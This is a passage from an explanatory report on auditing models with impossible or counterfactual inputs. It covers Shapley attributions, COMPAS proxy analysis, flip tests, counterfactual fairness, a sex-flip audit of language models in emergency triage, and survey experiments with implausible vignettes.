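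In the second example, a scientist is looking for genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they also credited genes that the regression had dropped. The model was only a means of learning about biology, so it did not matter which genes it used.

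An auditor checking whether a lender's program uses a forbidden field needs interventional values, so impossible inputs are useful for that check. To find out which facts about people are associated with high scores in use, the auditor needs conditional values. An audit can report both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them in a fairness audit on four prediction tasks from US census data.

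### Proxy discrimination and COMPAS

An audit for discrimination can benefit from a measure that assigns importance to an input the model does not use. A lender may remove race from its data and still treat racial groups differently, because postcode or another permitted input acts as a proxy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over this "indirect influence". Some researchers want a measure to detect it, while others consider it paradoxical to assign importance to an input that has no effect.

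Chen and colleagues used health data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. If the omitted variable were race, the conditional value could reveal a proxy for it, although the researchers add that a plain correlation analysis could too.

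Mase and colleagues applied this idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not take race as an input, and its program is secret. Cohort Shapley, the method they used, needs only a list of predictions. For a given defendant, v(S) is the average prediction for everyone who matches that defendant on the facts in S, so the calculation uses only real records.

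The analysis used 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and five facts about each: race, gender, age group, number of prior offences, and whether the charge was a felony. The prediction was 1 if COMPAS placed the defendant in the top six of its ten risk bands, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average Shapley value of race for three quantities.

| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
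|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Recorded as reoffending within two years | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Recorded minus predicted | −0.035 | +0.054 |

For the predictions, the value of race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every white one. COMPAS predicted reoffending about 25 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, based on the sum of the average values of all five facts, and race accounts for about 17 of those points.

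These figures measure how much the expected prediction changes when someone learns the defendant's race. They do not show the effect of changing race in the defendant's file, which had no race field. About half of the change in the expected prediction also appears in the records of who was arrested again. The other half is more troubling because it reflects predictions that were, on average, too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants.

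Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a variable missing from their data could change the size or even the sign of the effects. COMPAS also used more information than these five facts, and the records count arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

Cohort Shapley can show a link where there is no real proxy. In another of Mase and colleagues' examples, the program is x₁ − 2x₂ and all combinations of three inputs are equally common, except that (1, 1, 0) cannot occur. For the target (0, 0, 0), x₃, which the program does not read, gets a value of 2/63, or about 0.03, because that one combination is missing. The method can also understate a link. If an analysis includes both race and a close proxy for it, the two share the credit and race appears less important.

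A factorial audit would not have found any of this. If a program has no race field, varying race in the grid cannot change the output, no matter how many realistic or impossible people the grid includes. Evidence about proxies has to come from how race correlates with the other inputs among real defendants.

### Compromises between the two methods

No attribution method can combine all the advantages of both approaches. The earlier programs f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same output on every possible input, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A method that depends only on behaviour at possible inputs must therefore give both programs the same attributions. If it also never credits an unread input, x₂ must get zero because f does not read it, and x₁ must get zero because g does not read it. The attributions would then add up to 0, but for the record (1, 1) they have to add up to 0.5.

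Later proposals therefore give up part of one advantage. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), Yeh, Lee and colleagues multiply each output by the probability of its input, so that v(S) becomes f(x)p(x) at the combined input x. Impossible cases then have a value of zero, and all three attributions for the loan function are zero. They also want to limit the influence of rare cases, and show that conditional values, too, can depend heavily on a model's outputs in regions with little data.

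Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this method explains the product f(x)p(x) and not the model. Even a model that returned 0.5 for everybody would get non-zero attributions, because some values make a person more typical than others. Their own method, ManifoldShap, sets inputs by hand but averages only over combinations inside a chosen region Z, such as the region where data are reasonably common:

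v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over draws for which the combined input lies in Z

One test compared ManifoldShap with the interventional and conditional methods, using two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and two models with no measurable error on test data. The first model returned x₁ everywhere. The second did the same in a region holding about 99.9% of the data but depended strongly on x₂ outside it. For the first model, the interventional method correctly ranked x₁ above x₂ for all 500 records, while ManifoldShap ranked x₂ first for 4% of them and the conditional method did so for more than 30%. For the second model, the interventional method ranked x₂ first for over half of the records and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

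Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the region Z brings the results closer to interventional values but makes them more sensitive to behaviour on unrealistic inputs. When two inputs are always equal and Z contains only possible cases, ManifoldShap gives each input 0.25 for the program f = x₁, as the conditional method does. Both compromises also require estimating where realistic data end, which is hard.

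### Assumptions that would justify the inference

To draw a conclusion about behaviour in use from an impossible case, an auditor has to assume something about how the model works. One possible assumption is additivity, meaning that the inputs do not interact. In the twelve-cell triage grid, pregnancy raises the output for a 30-year-old woman from 0.1 to 0.6. The output for a 30-year-old man who is not pregnant is also 0.1, so an additive model would return 0.6 for a pregnant man of that age. This model returns 0.9, so it is not additive, and the increase of 0.8 for men cannot be used to infer the increase of 0.5 for women.

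An auditor could not have found this from the seven possible cells, since the additive regression in the previous section fits them all. An auditor can look for interactions among real cases, but finding none does not show that the model is additive for other inputs. Documentation may help if the vendor states that the model is a regression without interactions. The auditor should also check the scale on which the model is additive, since a logistic regression is additive in log odds and not in probabilities.

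Smoothness is a weaker assumption. It says that similar inputs get similar outputs, or formally that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. Suppose that a change of one unit in systolic blood pressure never moves the triage output by more than half a percentage point. The output for an impossible reading of 78 over 80 is then within one point of the output for 80 over 80, at the edge of the possible range. To check the assumption, the auditor can change the blood pressure of many real records in small steps and note the largest jump. This only gives a minimum for L, since a larger jump may lie between the tested values, as it can at the splits of a decision tree. Smoothness is of little help with the pregnant man, because there are no small steps between "male" and "female".

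The auditor might instead assume that the model handles impossible and real cases through the same internal computation. This holds for a program that adds points for symptoms and then for pregnancy, but not if the program has a separate rule for contradictory records. With access to the code, the auditor can trace the steps applied to each record. In a neural network, the auditor can look for an internal quantity that seems to represent pregnancy, alter it while the network processes real records, and see whether the output changes as it did for the impossible ones. This test on real records is essential if the auditor found the quantity using synthetic examples.

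An auditor without access to the model's internals can still test whether its behaviour on impossible cases predicts its behaviour on real ones. The auditor measures the effects of many attributes at impossible settings, writes down the effects these predict at possible settings, and then queries the model at the possible settings. If most of the predictions are correct, the auditor has more reason to rely on impossible cases for a similar attribute in the same model. This would be pointless for a small grid, because the auditor can query every real cell. It could be worthwhile where realistic tests take a lot of work, for example if a clinician has to write a full set of notes for each patient.

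## Changing a protected attribute while holding the rest fixed

To look for discrimination, auditors often run a model on a person's record, change only a protected attribute such as sex or race, and run the model again. This is a flip test. If x stands for the other attributes, and a and a′ for two values of the protected one, the model fails the test for that record when

f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′).

In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use "causal fairness" for the requirement that changing a protected attribute while holding the rest fixed does not affect the output. They note that this requirement is easy to apply but ignores how the protected attribute is related to the others.

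Many tools built around this test come from software engineering, where a prediction that changes with the protected attribute counts as a bug. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines an "individual discriminatory instance" as a record for which a second record exists with the same non-protected attributes, a different value of a protected attribute and a different prediction. One such second record is enough, so a model has more chances to fail on an attribute with many values, such as age, than on an attribute with two.

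The tools search for as many of these instances as they can find, so their counts depend on the search method and running time. The share of real records that fail the test is more informative about behaviour in use. Xiao and colleagues measured this share, and the share among randomly sampled inputs, for a neural network that predicts income from census data. They then retrained the network on discriminatory instances their tool had found.

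| Attribute and model | Random inputs that fail | Real records that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Race, original model | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Race, retrained model | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Age, original model | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| Age, retrained model | 5.9% | 17.3% |

Random inputs understated the failure rate by more than half. They also overstated the benefit of the retraining. For race, failures fell by 65% on random inputs but by 47% on real records.

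### Female husbands and male wives

Flipping a protected attribute can turn a real record into a contradictory one, as overwriting a column for a partial dependence plot can. If the test flipped sex, the twelve-cell triage model would fail it for 5% of the hospital's patients. These patients are all pregnant 30-year-old women, whom the test would compare with pregnant men.

The Adult census data in the table have the same problem on a larger scale. They have a relationship column as well as a sex column, and about 45% of the training records list the relationship as "Husband" or "Wife". Changing only sex turns these people into female husbands and male wives, which are contradictions in data from 1994, when no US state recognised same-sex marriage.

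Suppose a model gives a husband and a wife with the same job a 45% chance of a high income, but gives a record marked both female and husband 20%. The flip test, which changes only the sex field, then shows a 25-point penalty for women, even though the model gives the husband and wife the same prediction. Now suppose the model uses only the relationship field and gives husbands 45% and wives 20%. Changing the sex field has no effect, so the model passes the test despite the gap between husbands and wives. In both cases the useful comparison is between a male husband and a female wife, which requires changing both fields.

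Xiao and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.09 between the protected attributes and the other attributes in the Adult dataset. But an average over a dozen columns can be low even if one column almost completely determines sex for nearly half the people.

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, deliberately place no restrictions on how a protected attribute combines with the other attributes. They argue that such restrictions can be discriminatory, and give the example of talented students who graduate from university very young. This is a good reason to keep implausible cases in a test, but it doesn't apply to impossible ones.

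### Counterfactual fairness

In 2017 Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed a requirement that follows the consequences of the change through. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. To work this out, an auditor needs a causal model, a set of equations that say how the protected attribute A and some background factors U produce the other attributes X. The background factors are whatever shapes a person's record without depending on A. The decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

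P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every group a′. Here Ŷ(a′, U) is the decision that results when the equations run with A set to a′ and the same U. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual record, because the record is the evidence about U. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors U from the actual record.
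2. Change A from a to a′.
3. Recompute every attribute that depends on A, and run the model on the new record.

For example, suppose a firm promotes everyone with at least ten years of tenure, and that tenure follows the equation

T = 10 − 3A + U,

where A is 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. The three-year difference might come from career breaks to look after children. A man with T = 12 must have U = 2. With A changed to 1 and U kept at 2, his tenure becomes 10 − 3 + 2 = 9.

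| Record | Tenure | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|
| The actual man | 12 | Yes |
| Flip test: a woman with the same tenure | 12 | Yes |
| Counterfactual: a woman with the same U | 9 | No |

The firm's rule does not use sex as an input, so it passes the flip test for everybody. It fails the counterfactual test for anyone whose U is at least 0 but below 3. Men in this range are promoted but would not have been as women, and women in this range are not promoted but would have been as men. If U is spread evenly from −5 to 5, 30% of each sex fall in this range.

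With that spread, men's tenure runs from 5 to 15 years and women's from 2 to 12. A flip test on a man with 14 years produces a woman with 14 years, which is outside the women's range. The three-step calculation gives her 11 years, which is within it. Carrying the change through to the attributes it affects can therefore make a test more realistic, as well as changing what it measures.

The firm could satisfy counterfactual fairness by adding three years to every woman's tenure. Promotion would then depend on T + 3A, which equals 10 + U and doesn't vary with sex. But this rule fails the flip test, since the firm would promote a woman with nine years of tenure and refuse a man with the same tenure. In this example, a minimum-tenure rule can pass both tests only if it promotes everybody or nobody.

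The accuracy of a counterfactual result depends on equations that the records alone cannot confirm. If women's tenure followed T = 7 − U instead of T = 7 + U, the distribution of tenure among women would be identical, because U is symmetric around zero. But the man with 12 years would become a woman with 5 instead of 9. The auditor has to justify the choice between these equations with knowledge about careers.

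### Realistic pairs without a causal model

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, try to do without causal equations. Despite its name, their tool does not run a flip test in the sense used here. It pairs each member of one group with a similar member of the other and compares the model's outputs for the two. To choose the pairs it uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Among all one-to-one matchings G between n women and n men, it looks for the one that minimises

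(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, G(xᵢ)),

where the cost c grows with the difference between the two records. (Black and colleagues add up the absolute differences across attributes and square the sum.) In the tenure example, the cheapest matching keeps people in order of tenure, so it pairs the man with 12 years with a woman with 9, as the causal model did. It would do so whatever had caused the three-year gap.

For larger problems, the tool approximates the matching with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces artificial records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The counterpart is then an artificial person, so Black and colleagues checked how realistic these people were. For each attribute, they reported the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the artificial and real values. It runs from 0 for a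 perfect match to 1, and theirs ranged from 0.007 to 0.110. This check covers one attribute at a time, so it cannot detect combinations such as a female husband. They also tested whether a regression fitted to real records predicted each attribute equally well in the artificial ones, which checks how attributes combine, but only on average.

The tool can find differences in models that have no protected attribute to flip. Black and colleagues built a deliberately biased model from Chicago arrest data. The model marked people as high or low risk using only their age and number of narcotics arrests. Of the 3,683 Black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had a white counterpart whom it marked as low risk. Only four Black people whom it marked as low risk had a white counterpart whom it marked as high risk.

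Another test used invented job applicants and a model designed to equalise hiring rates. The model hired men and women at similar rates (27% and 30%), but of 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. The women in the second group had much longer hair than their counterparts, and the model used hair length as an input. Some of these differences in outcome are probably noise. When Black and colleagues matched two samples from the same distribution, where no output should have changed, they still found 167 changes in one direction and 148 in the other.

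They also compared their tool with the causal approach on data about law students. Kusner and colleagues had assumed that an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", affects both university grades and admission test scores, and that it is independent of race and sex. The auditor infers each student's knowledge, changes the student's race, and generates new grades and scores. For a model that predicts who will finish in the top half of the class, this changed the prediction from bottom to top half for 811 Black students, while optimal transport did so for 835. Neither method changed any prediction in the other direction. The two groups of students were similar, but those found by optimal transport tended to have higher grades and scores.

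Measuring the distance between two people does not show which differences between them are acceptable. Black and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that uses only the number of prior arrests, in an invented population where one group tends to have more arrests than the other. Their tool flags 2,572 of the 10,000 people in that group because it pairs them with people who have fewer arrests. A test that compares people with similar numbers of arrests finds much less. Black and colleagues consider this kind of test more suitable if arrests are a good reason for a high risk score, but their tool seems better if biased policing has skewed the arrest numbers.

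Latent Imitator, the tool by Xiao and colleagues, also uses a GAN, but uses it to choose which records to flip. It generates a million artificial records, runs the audited model on them, and estimates the boundary between the model's two predictions. It then moves the records close to that boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the prediction, and flips the protected attribute. In an hour, it found an average of about 150,000 discriminatory instances per test on neural networks, three times as many as the best of six other tools.

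Xiao and colleagues measured naturalness by averaging two scores, one for how closely the distribution of each column matches the real data and one for how closely pairs of columns do. Latent Imitator scored 80–83%, and competing tools scored 41–74%. But the score covers only the generated records, not the counterparts created by changing the protected attribute. For example, a male husband raises the score, but the female husband he is compared with isn't counted. The tool also seeks out borderline cases, so its totals are weak evidence of how often real people would get a different decision.

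Du and Chen guide the search with a causal graph estimated from the training data. Their method picks the attribute that the protected one directly affects most. For race in a law school dataset, this was the admission test score. The search then starts from pairs that may differ in both attributes, and keeps these two fixed while it varies the others. Adding this step to existing tools improved their results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%), and it did better than choosing the second attribute by correlation in 64%.

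To keep the records realistic, Du and Chen restrict each value to the range seen in the training data and try to pair every generated record with an original one. But the final pairs differ only in the protected attribute. The tool uses causal knowledge to find more failed flips, but unlike counterfactual fairness, it doesn't adjust the rest of the person's record, so a real husband's record can still be paired with one that is female but otherwise identical.

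### Text in which the group matters

In text, an auditor flips a word instead of a field. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied models that estimate whether an online comment is toxic. Their original model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. To measure such differences over many comments, they calculated

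gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where the average covers every comment x′ made by swapping an identity word in x for another. For short comments from an internet forum, the average gap was 0.140 when the original comment was harmless and 0.241 when it was toxic.

Some of these gaps are justified. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good model should rate them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Both sentences are free of contradiction, unlike the phrase "female husband", but the correct rating changes with the word.

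They expected fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, which mostly stay harmless when one group is swapped for another. A comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group usually becomes harmless after the swap. They therefore focused on harmless comments, while noting exceptions such as "black power", which becomes "white power".

Forcing a model to pass the flip test can make it worse at its task. One training method penalises any gap between the model's scores for a comment and its flipped version. At its strongest setting, it reduced the gap to 0.002 for harmless comments and 0.004 for toxic ones, including asymmetric pairs, whose scores ought to differ. The new model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had asymmetric counterparts. It caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric.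 Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem, because the model learned to treat identity words alike in toxic comments too.

A model can also pass the test by giving poor answers to both inputs. Another version replaced all the identity words on its list with a single placeholder, which guarantees a gap of zero for those words. This version gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same 61% chance of being toxic.

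Contradictions can occur in text too. Garg and colleagues point out that turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews also requires replacing "church" with "temple". Replacing only "Christians" leaves a mismatch much like that of the female husband, and the model may react to it.

### Emergency patients who change sex

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a flip test on a task close to this report's running example. They took 9,368 patient descriptions from the emergency records of a Boston hospital and asked five language models to assign each an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then changed the patient's sex and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, history and medication the same.

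They made no second version of 22 descriptions because the complaint, such as pregnancy or a prostate problem, was linked to one sex. The number is small partly because they had already removed 4,577 obstetric visits from the hospital data. Leaving these patients out avoids creating pregnant men, but the flips therefore provide no evidence about how the models treat pregnant women. Some contradictions may remain among the other 9,346 pairs, because the exclusions depended on the complaint and the medication list did not change. For example, a woman taking an oral contraceptive could become a man taking one.

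The table shows how often the two versions of a patient received different levels. The ratio is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. For the last column, Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and sex from both versions.

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Ratio, women to men | Pairs with different levels after removal |
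|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews present removing the name, age and sex as a way to reduce bias, with mixed success, but it also provides a check for noise. The two versions should then be the same text, so any remaining difference in output must come from randomness in how the model runs. They used the setting meant to make outputs repeatable, but this doesn't always work. For Gemini, almost all the flips disappear, so they were probably responses to the name and sex. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, identical texts received different levels about as often as the flipped pairs did, or more often. Much of their flip rate may therefore be noise, although a model might also become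 less consistent when it has less information. Young and Matthews measured repeatability directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, since noise should not favour either sex. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man. After subtracting flips in the opposite direction, the imbalance was about 4.4% of all pairs, compared with 1.7% for Gemini. It was greatest for chest pain, where 91 of DeepSeek's flips disadvantaged the woman and 10 disadvantaged the man.

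A further experiment with DeepSeek separated the name from the stated sex. Changing only the stated sex and the pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57. Replacing the name with another of the same sex and race gave 1.02, which shows no clear effect in either direction. Changing the name and the stated sex together gave the full 2.15. Changing a protected attribute in text therefore involves several markers, and the result depends on which ones the auditor changes.

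Equal treatment is not always correct in medicine. A young woman with abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy (an embryo growing outside the womb), which could justify giving her a more urgent level than a man. Such cases are called asymmetric counterfactuals. They do not explain DeepSeek's results, because when its level flipped for abdominal pain, women got the less urgent one 2.41 times as often as men.

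These rates describe the audit's mix of patients, which Young and Matthews balanced across urgency levels and types of complaint. Patients at the most urgent level make up 16.8% of the audit but 5.9% of the hospital's cases. Estimating the rates in actual use would require importance weights.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six models medical exam questions and asked them to make the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. An automated judge then rated how plausible the changes were. For a question about a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel, GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman. The judge rated this change 5 out of 5 for plausibility, which is reasonable because women get the same disease. The study classes the attempt as invalid only because the correct answer stayed the same.

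Another part of the study did produce contradictory patients. A script placed one of six descriptions, such as "A 45-year-old white male", at the start of each question. One question was about a 25-year-old woman with double vision, so adding that description made the patient both a 45-year-old man and a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence. The medical model MedGemma 27B changed its answer for four of the six descriptions, and an automated judge flagged two of its explanations as evidence of stereotyping. The plausibility judge did not rate these patients, because it rated only the changes that the models themselves proposed.

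Across all 5,400 comparisons, 20.3% of answers changed. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random, and an unknown number of questions contained contradictions, so this figure does not isolate the effect of race or sex. Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention.

### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex while keeping the person otherwise the same. Garg and colleagues cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who in 2019 criticised counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination. The objection is that if race is socially constructed, it may be unreasonable to try to modify race together with all the factors associated with it. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have made a similar argument about sex in machine learning.

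The argument depends on the difference between causing something and being part of it. The tenure equation treats a person's sex as separate from the shorter tenure it causes. But if being a woman in a particular society partly consists in being expected to interrupt a career for children, and in being treated accordingly by employers, then an auditor cannot change sex while holding everything else fixed. Similarly, nobody can ask what a chess rook would be worth if it moved like a bishop but was still a rook, because its way of moving makes it a rook.

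If this is right, a flip test compares a man with someone who is labelled a woman but has a man's history. Counterfactual fairness also has a problem, because it needs background factors that sex or race has not shaped. In the law school example, the auditor must assume that there is a quantity called knowledge that is independent of race, even though race may have affected a student's schooling from the start. The objection applies less to the pairs that optimal transport produces, which are meant to be similar people from two groups. Black and colleagues do not claim that one person in a pair is what the other would have been had they belonged to the other group.

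The objection is much weaker when the question is about a program. Garg and colleagues reply that they change identity words in a text, not anybody's identity, and that this is a well-defined intervention. Changing a field in a form is also well defined, as Janzing and colleagues argued for program inputs in general. If changing only the sex field turns a lender's approval into a refusal, the model uses that field. That can matter legally, since discrimination law may forbid a decision-maker to treat people differently because of such a marker.

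This reply justifies the flip test only as a test of whether a model uses the protected attribute directly. A pass is weak evidence of fairness, because a model without a race field, such as COMPAS or the Chicago model, passes automatically. Black and colleagues point out that the rules on disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom do not require a causal link to the protected attribute. A model could pass every flip test and still be unlawful under them.

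If changing a person's recorded sex changes the model's output, that is good evidence that the model uses sex directly, provided both records could belong to real people. If the altered record describes a female husband or a pregnant man, the model is still responding to the field, but perhaps only because the record contradicts itself. An auditor can often avoid this by changing every field that has to agree, such as changing "Husband" to "Wife" along with the sex, while keeping the person's job and tenure the same. This requires no causal equations, but the auditor must decide which fields are just other labels for sex and which are facts about the person's life. That is easy for "Husband" but harder for a first name or a history of part-time work.

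## How people respond to odd profiles in survey experiments

Survey researchers worry that people, too, may react to a contradiction instead of to the attributes a study is about. The dispute goes back at least to 1980, when Faia criticised Alves and Rossi for using vignettes with contradictory attributes. Faia expected respondents to treat the survey as an intelligence test and look for anomalies, and so give the contradictory attributes too much weight. Others feared that people would stop taking the task seriously and answer carelessly or quit. People might also ignore those attributes because they no longer believed them.

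Many researchers removed odd vignettes before the survey began. In *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität im Faktoriellen Survey*, Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009) point out that this makes the attributes correlated again. It also limits the survey to the world as it is, although researchers may want to know what people think of arrangements that don't exist. At the time, nobody had properly tested whether odd vignettes change people's answers.

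### Fair pay for lawyers without a degree

Between December 2007 and March 2008, Auspurg and her co-authors asked 460 students at several German universities to judge the pay of fictional employees. Each student saw seven or ten vignettes, which gave a job, a qualification, a monthly income after tax of between €250 and €15,000, and other facts. The students rated the pay from 1 (unfairly low) to 11 (unfairly high), with 6 as fair.

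The researchers had already removed logically impossible profiles, such as employees with no work experience who had been at their firm for years, but deliberately kept rare ones. Some of these, such as practising lawyers without a degree, were still impossible under German rules.

The study used about 60 earlier interviews with members of the public to decide which vignettes counted as implausible. Many of the interviewees had been annoyed by descriptions of lawyers with no legal qualification, and one asked who thinks up such nonsense. The study used two definitions of implausible. The first covered people without the usual qualification for their job, who made up 22.5% of the vignettes. The second covered incomes at least €3,000 above or below the real average for the job, which appeared in 23.9%.

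Of the 558 people who opened the survey, only 23 quit during the vignettes, and only 1.9% of the vignettes went unanswered. The researchers compared ratings before a student's first implausible vignette with ratings from that vignette onwards. Each student saw the vignettes in a random order, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing an implausible vignette from the effect of practice. The table shows how much each attribute changed the rating. A negative number means the same pay seemed less excessive.

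| Change in the vignette | Before the first implausible vignette | From that vignette onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational qualification instead of none | −0.97 | −0.57 |
| University degree instead of none | −1.39 | −0.78 |
| €100 more income a month | +0.161 | +0.055 |

(The first two rows use the definition based on qualifications, and the last row the one based on income.)

The attributes that contradicted each other lost influence, contrary to Faia's prediction. Auspurg and colleagues suggest that students took these attributes less seriously, but they call this explanation ad hoc and ask for replications. If further studies confirm the result, they would advise researchers to avoid implausible vignettes or at least use few of them.

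The result for income is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the first implausible vignette, every income was within €3,000 of the average for the job. At 0.161 points per €100, the full range of incomes would have moved the rating by almost 24 points, but the scale spans only 10. The effect per €100 therefore had to shrink once extreme incomes appeared, whatever the students thought of them.

The result for qualifications has a similar problem, because all the unqualified lawyers are in the second group. The drop may reflect only how students rated those lawyers, rather than a lasting change in how they rated the others. Comparing only the plausible vignettes rated before and after the first odd one would have been a better test.

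The students' answers remained about as consistent as before, but this doesn't show that they considered every attribute, because someone who looks at only one can also answer consistently. Likewise, when the same study compared vignettes with five and twelve attributes, the effect of a degree was little more than half as large with twelve, yet the same attributes explained almost as much of the variation in ratings (45%, compared with 47% with five).

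In their review *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, Treischl and Wolbring (2022) still listed the realism of vignettes among the unresolved problems.

### Tracking where people look

Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, ran a larger test and recorded respondents' eye movements. In a laboratory at Duke University, 147 people each made 60 choices between pairs of political candidates and 60 between pairs of would-be immigrants to the United States. Each choice appeared as a table with two columns, one for each candidate or immigrant, and eight rows of attributes. An eye tracker recorded the respondent's gaze 60 times a second. The researchers used these recordings to count fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

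Every participant went through four conditions in each scenario, in random order, with 15 choices per condition. "Incongruent" combinations were unusual but reasonable, while "nonsensical" ones were generally implausible. The last two columns show the chance that a profile contained at least one odd combination.

| Condition | Examples | Candidates | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0 | 0 |
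| Incongruent | Republican who supports higher taxes on the wealthy; female construction worker | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Nonsensical | 25-year-old who has been a US senator; refugee from France | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Combined | Both kinds | 0.72 | 0.79 |

With two profiles on the screen, more than nine in ten tables in the combined condition contained something odd.

The researchers registered competing predictions in advance. People might look at odd profiles for longer because they were confused, or for less time because they were frustrated. They might focus on the contradictory attributes or skip them as uninformative. Odd profiles might also encourage people to read one candidate's column from top to bottom, which would make a contradiction obvious, because people who compare two candidates row by row can miss it.

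Odd combinations barely changed respondents' overall attention. In each odd condition, Bansak and Jenke estimated how one more odd combination in a profile changed six measures of attention, which made 36 estimates across the two scenarios. Five were statistically significant, all of them small increases in the number of fixations, and the largest was 0.59 extra fixations per odd combination. Every effect was below 0.04 standard deviations, and all the confidence intervals lie between −0.03 and 0.06. These intervals rule out all but tiny effects on overall attention in this group, which is much stronger evidence than a statistically insignificant result alone.

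Effects on particular attributes were somewhat larger but followed no pattern. For example, respondents fixated slightly less often on a candidate's former profession when it was part of an odd pair in the incongruent and nonsensical conditions, but not in the combined condition. The largest effect was 0.16 standard deviations for candidates and 0.04 for immigrants, and 0.2 is considered small by a common rule of thumb.

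In all four conditions, people mostly compared the two profiles row by row. The biggest change, a rise of 3.1 percentage points in the share of tables read mainly by column, was not statistically significant. Bansak and Jenke accept in their online appendix that there may be small effects on reading order that their sample was too small to establish. They also found no sign that respondents became less attentive after they had seen more odd combinations.

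### Effects on the choices themselves

The effect of odd combinations on choices is harder to isolate, because adding them means changing the attributes. To create candidates who disagreed with their party, the researchers replaced a question about the retirement age with one about gun control, which voters care about more. They therefore relied mainly on comparisons within a condition, which they had not preregistered.

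In the combined condition, the researchers estimated each attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE) separately for profiles with few and with many odd combinations. The two sets of estimates did not differ systematically. The number of odd combinations in a profile had no significant effect on whether people chose it. The only significant differences between the normal and nonsensical conditions were for values that the researchers had swapped, such as a lawyer in place of a law enforcement officer.

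These results are less precise than those on attention. The combined condition has 147 × 15 × 2 = 4,410 candidate profiles. Comparing an attribute's effect between two halves of these profiles gives a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points for gender, which has two values, and 10 points for profession, which has six. This rough calculation ignores that each person made many choices. The study could have detected a collapse in the effect of a major attribute. But if odd profiles had halved a 10-point effect, as they seemed to do with the effect of a degree in the German study, it could easily have missed the change.

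Bansak and Jenke argue that the eye movements make a missed effect unlikely, since people look more at attributes that matter to them. This is reasonable evidence that respondents don't skip odd attributes, but weaker evidence against the explanation Auspurg and her co-authors proposed, because someone can read that a doctor never went to medical school and then decide not to take it seriously.

### Weighing attributes one at a time

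Bansak and Jenke's explanation is that respondents mostly weigh attributes separately. If people formed an overall picture of each candidate, a doctor without a medical degree should disrupt it. If they instead tally which candidate is better on each row, the contradiction hardly matters. This would also explain why conjoint experiments often find few interactions. Bansak and Jenke are uneasy about this conclusion because they suspect that people sometimes consider attributes together in real decisions. They note that conjoint results nevertheless closely match real purchases in marketing studies, and leave the question to future research.

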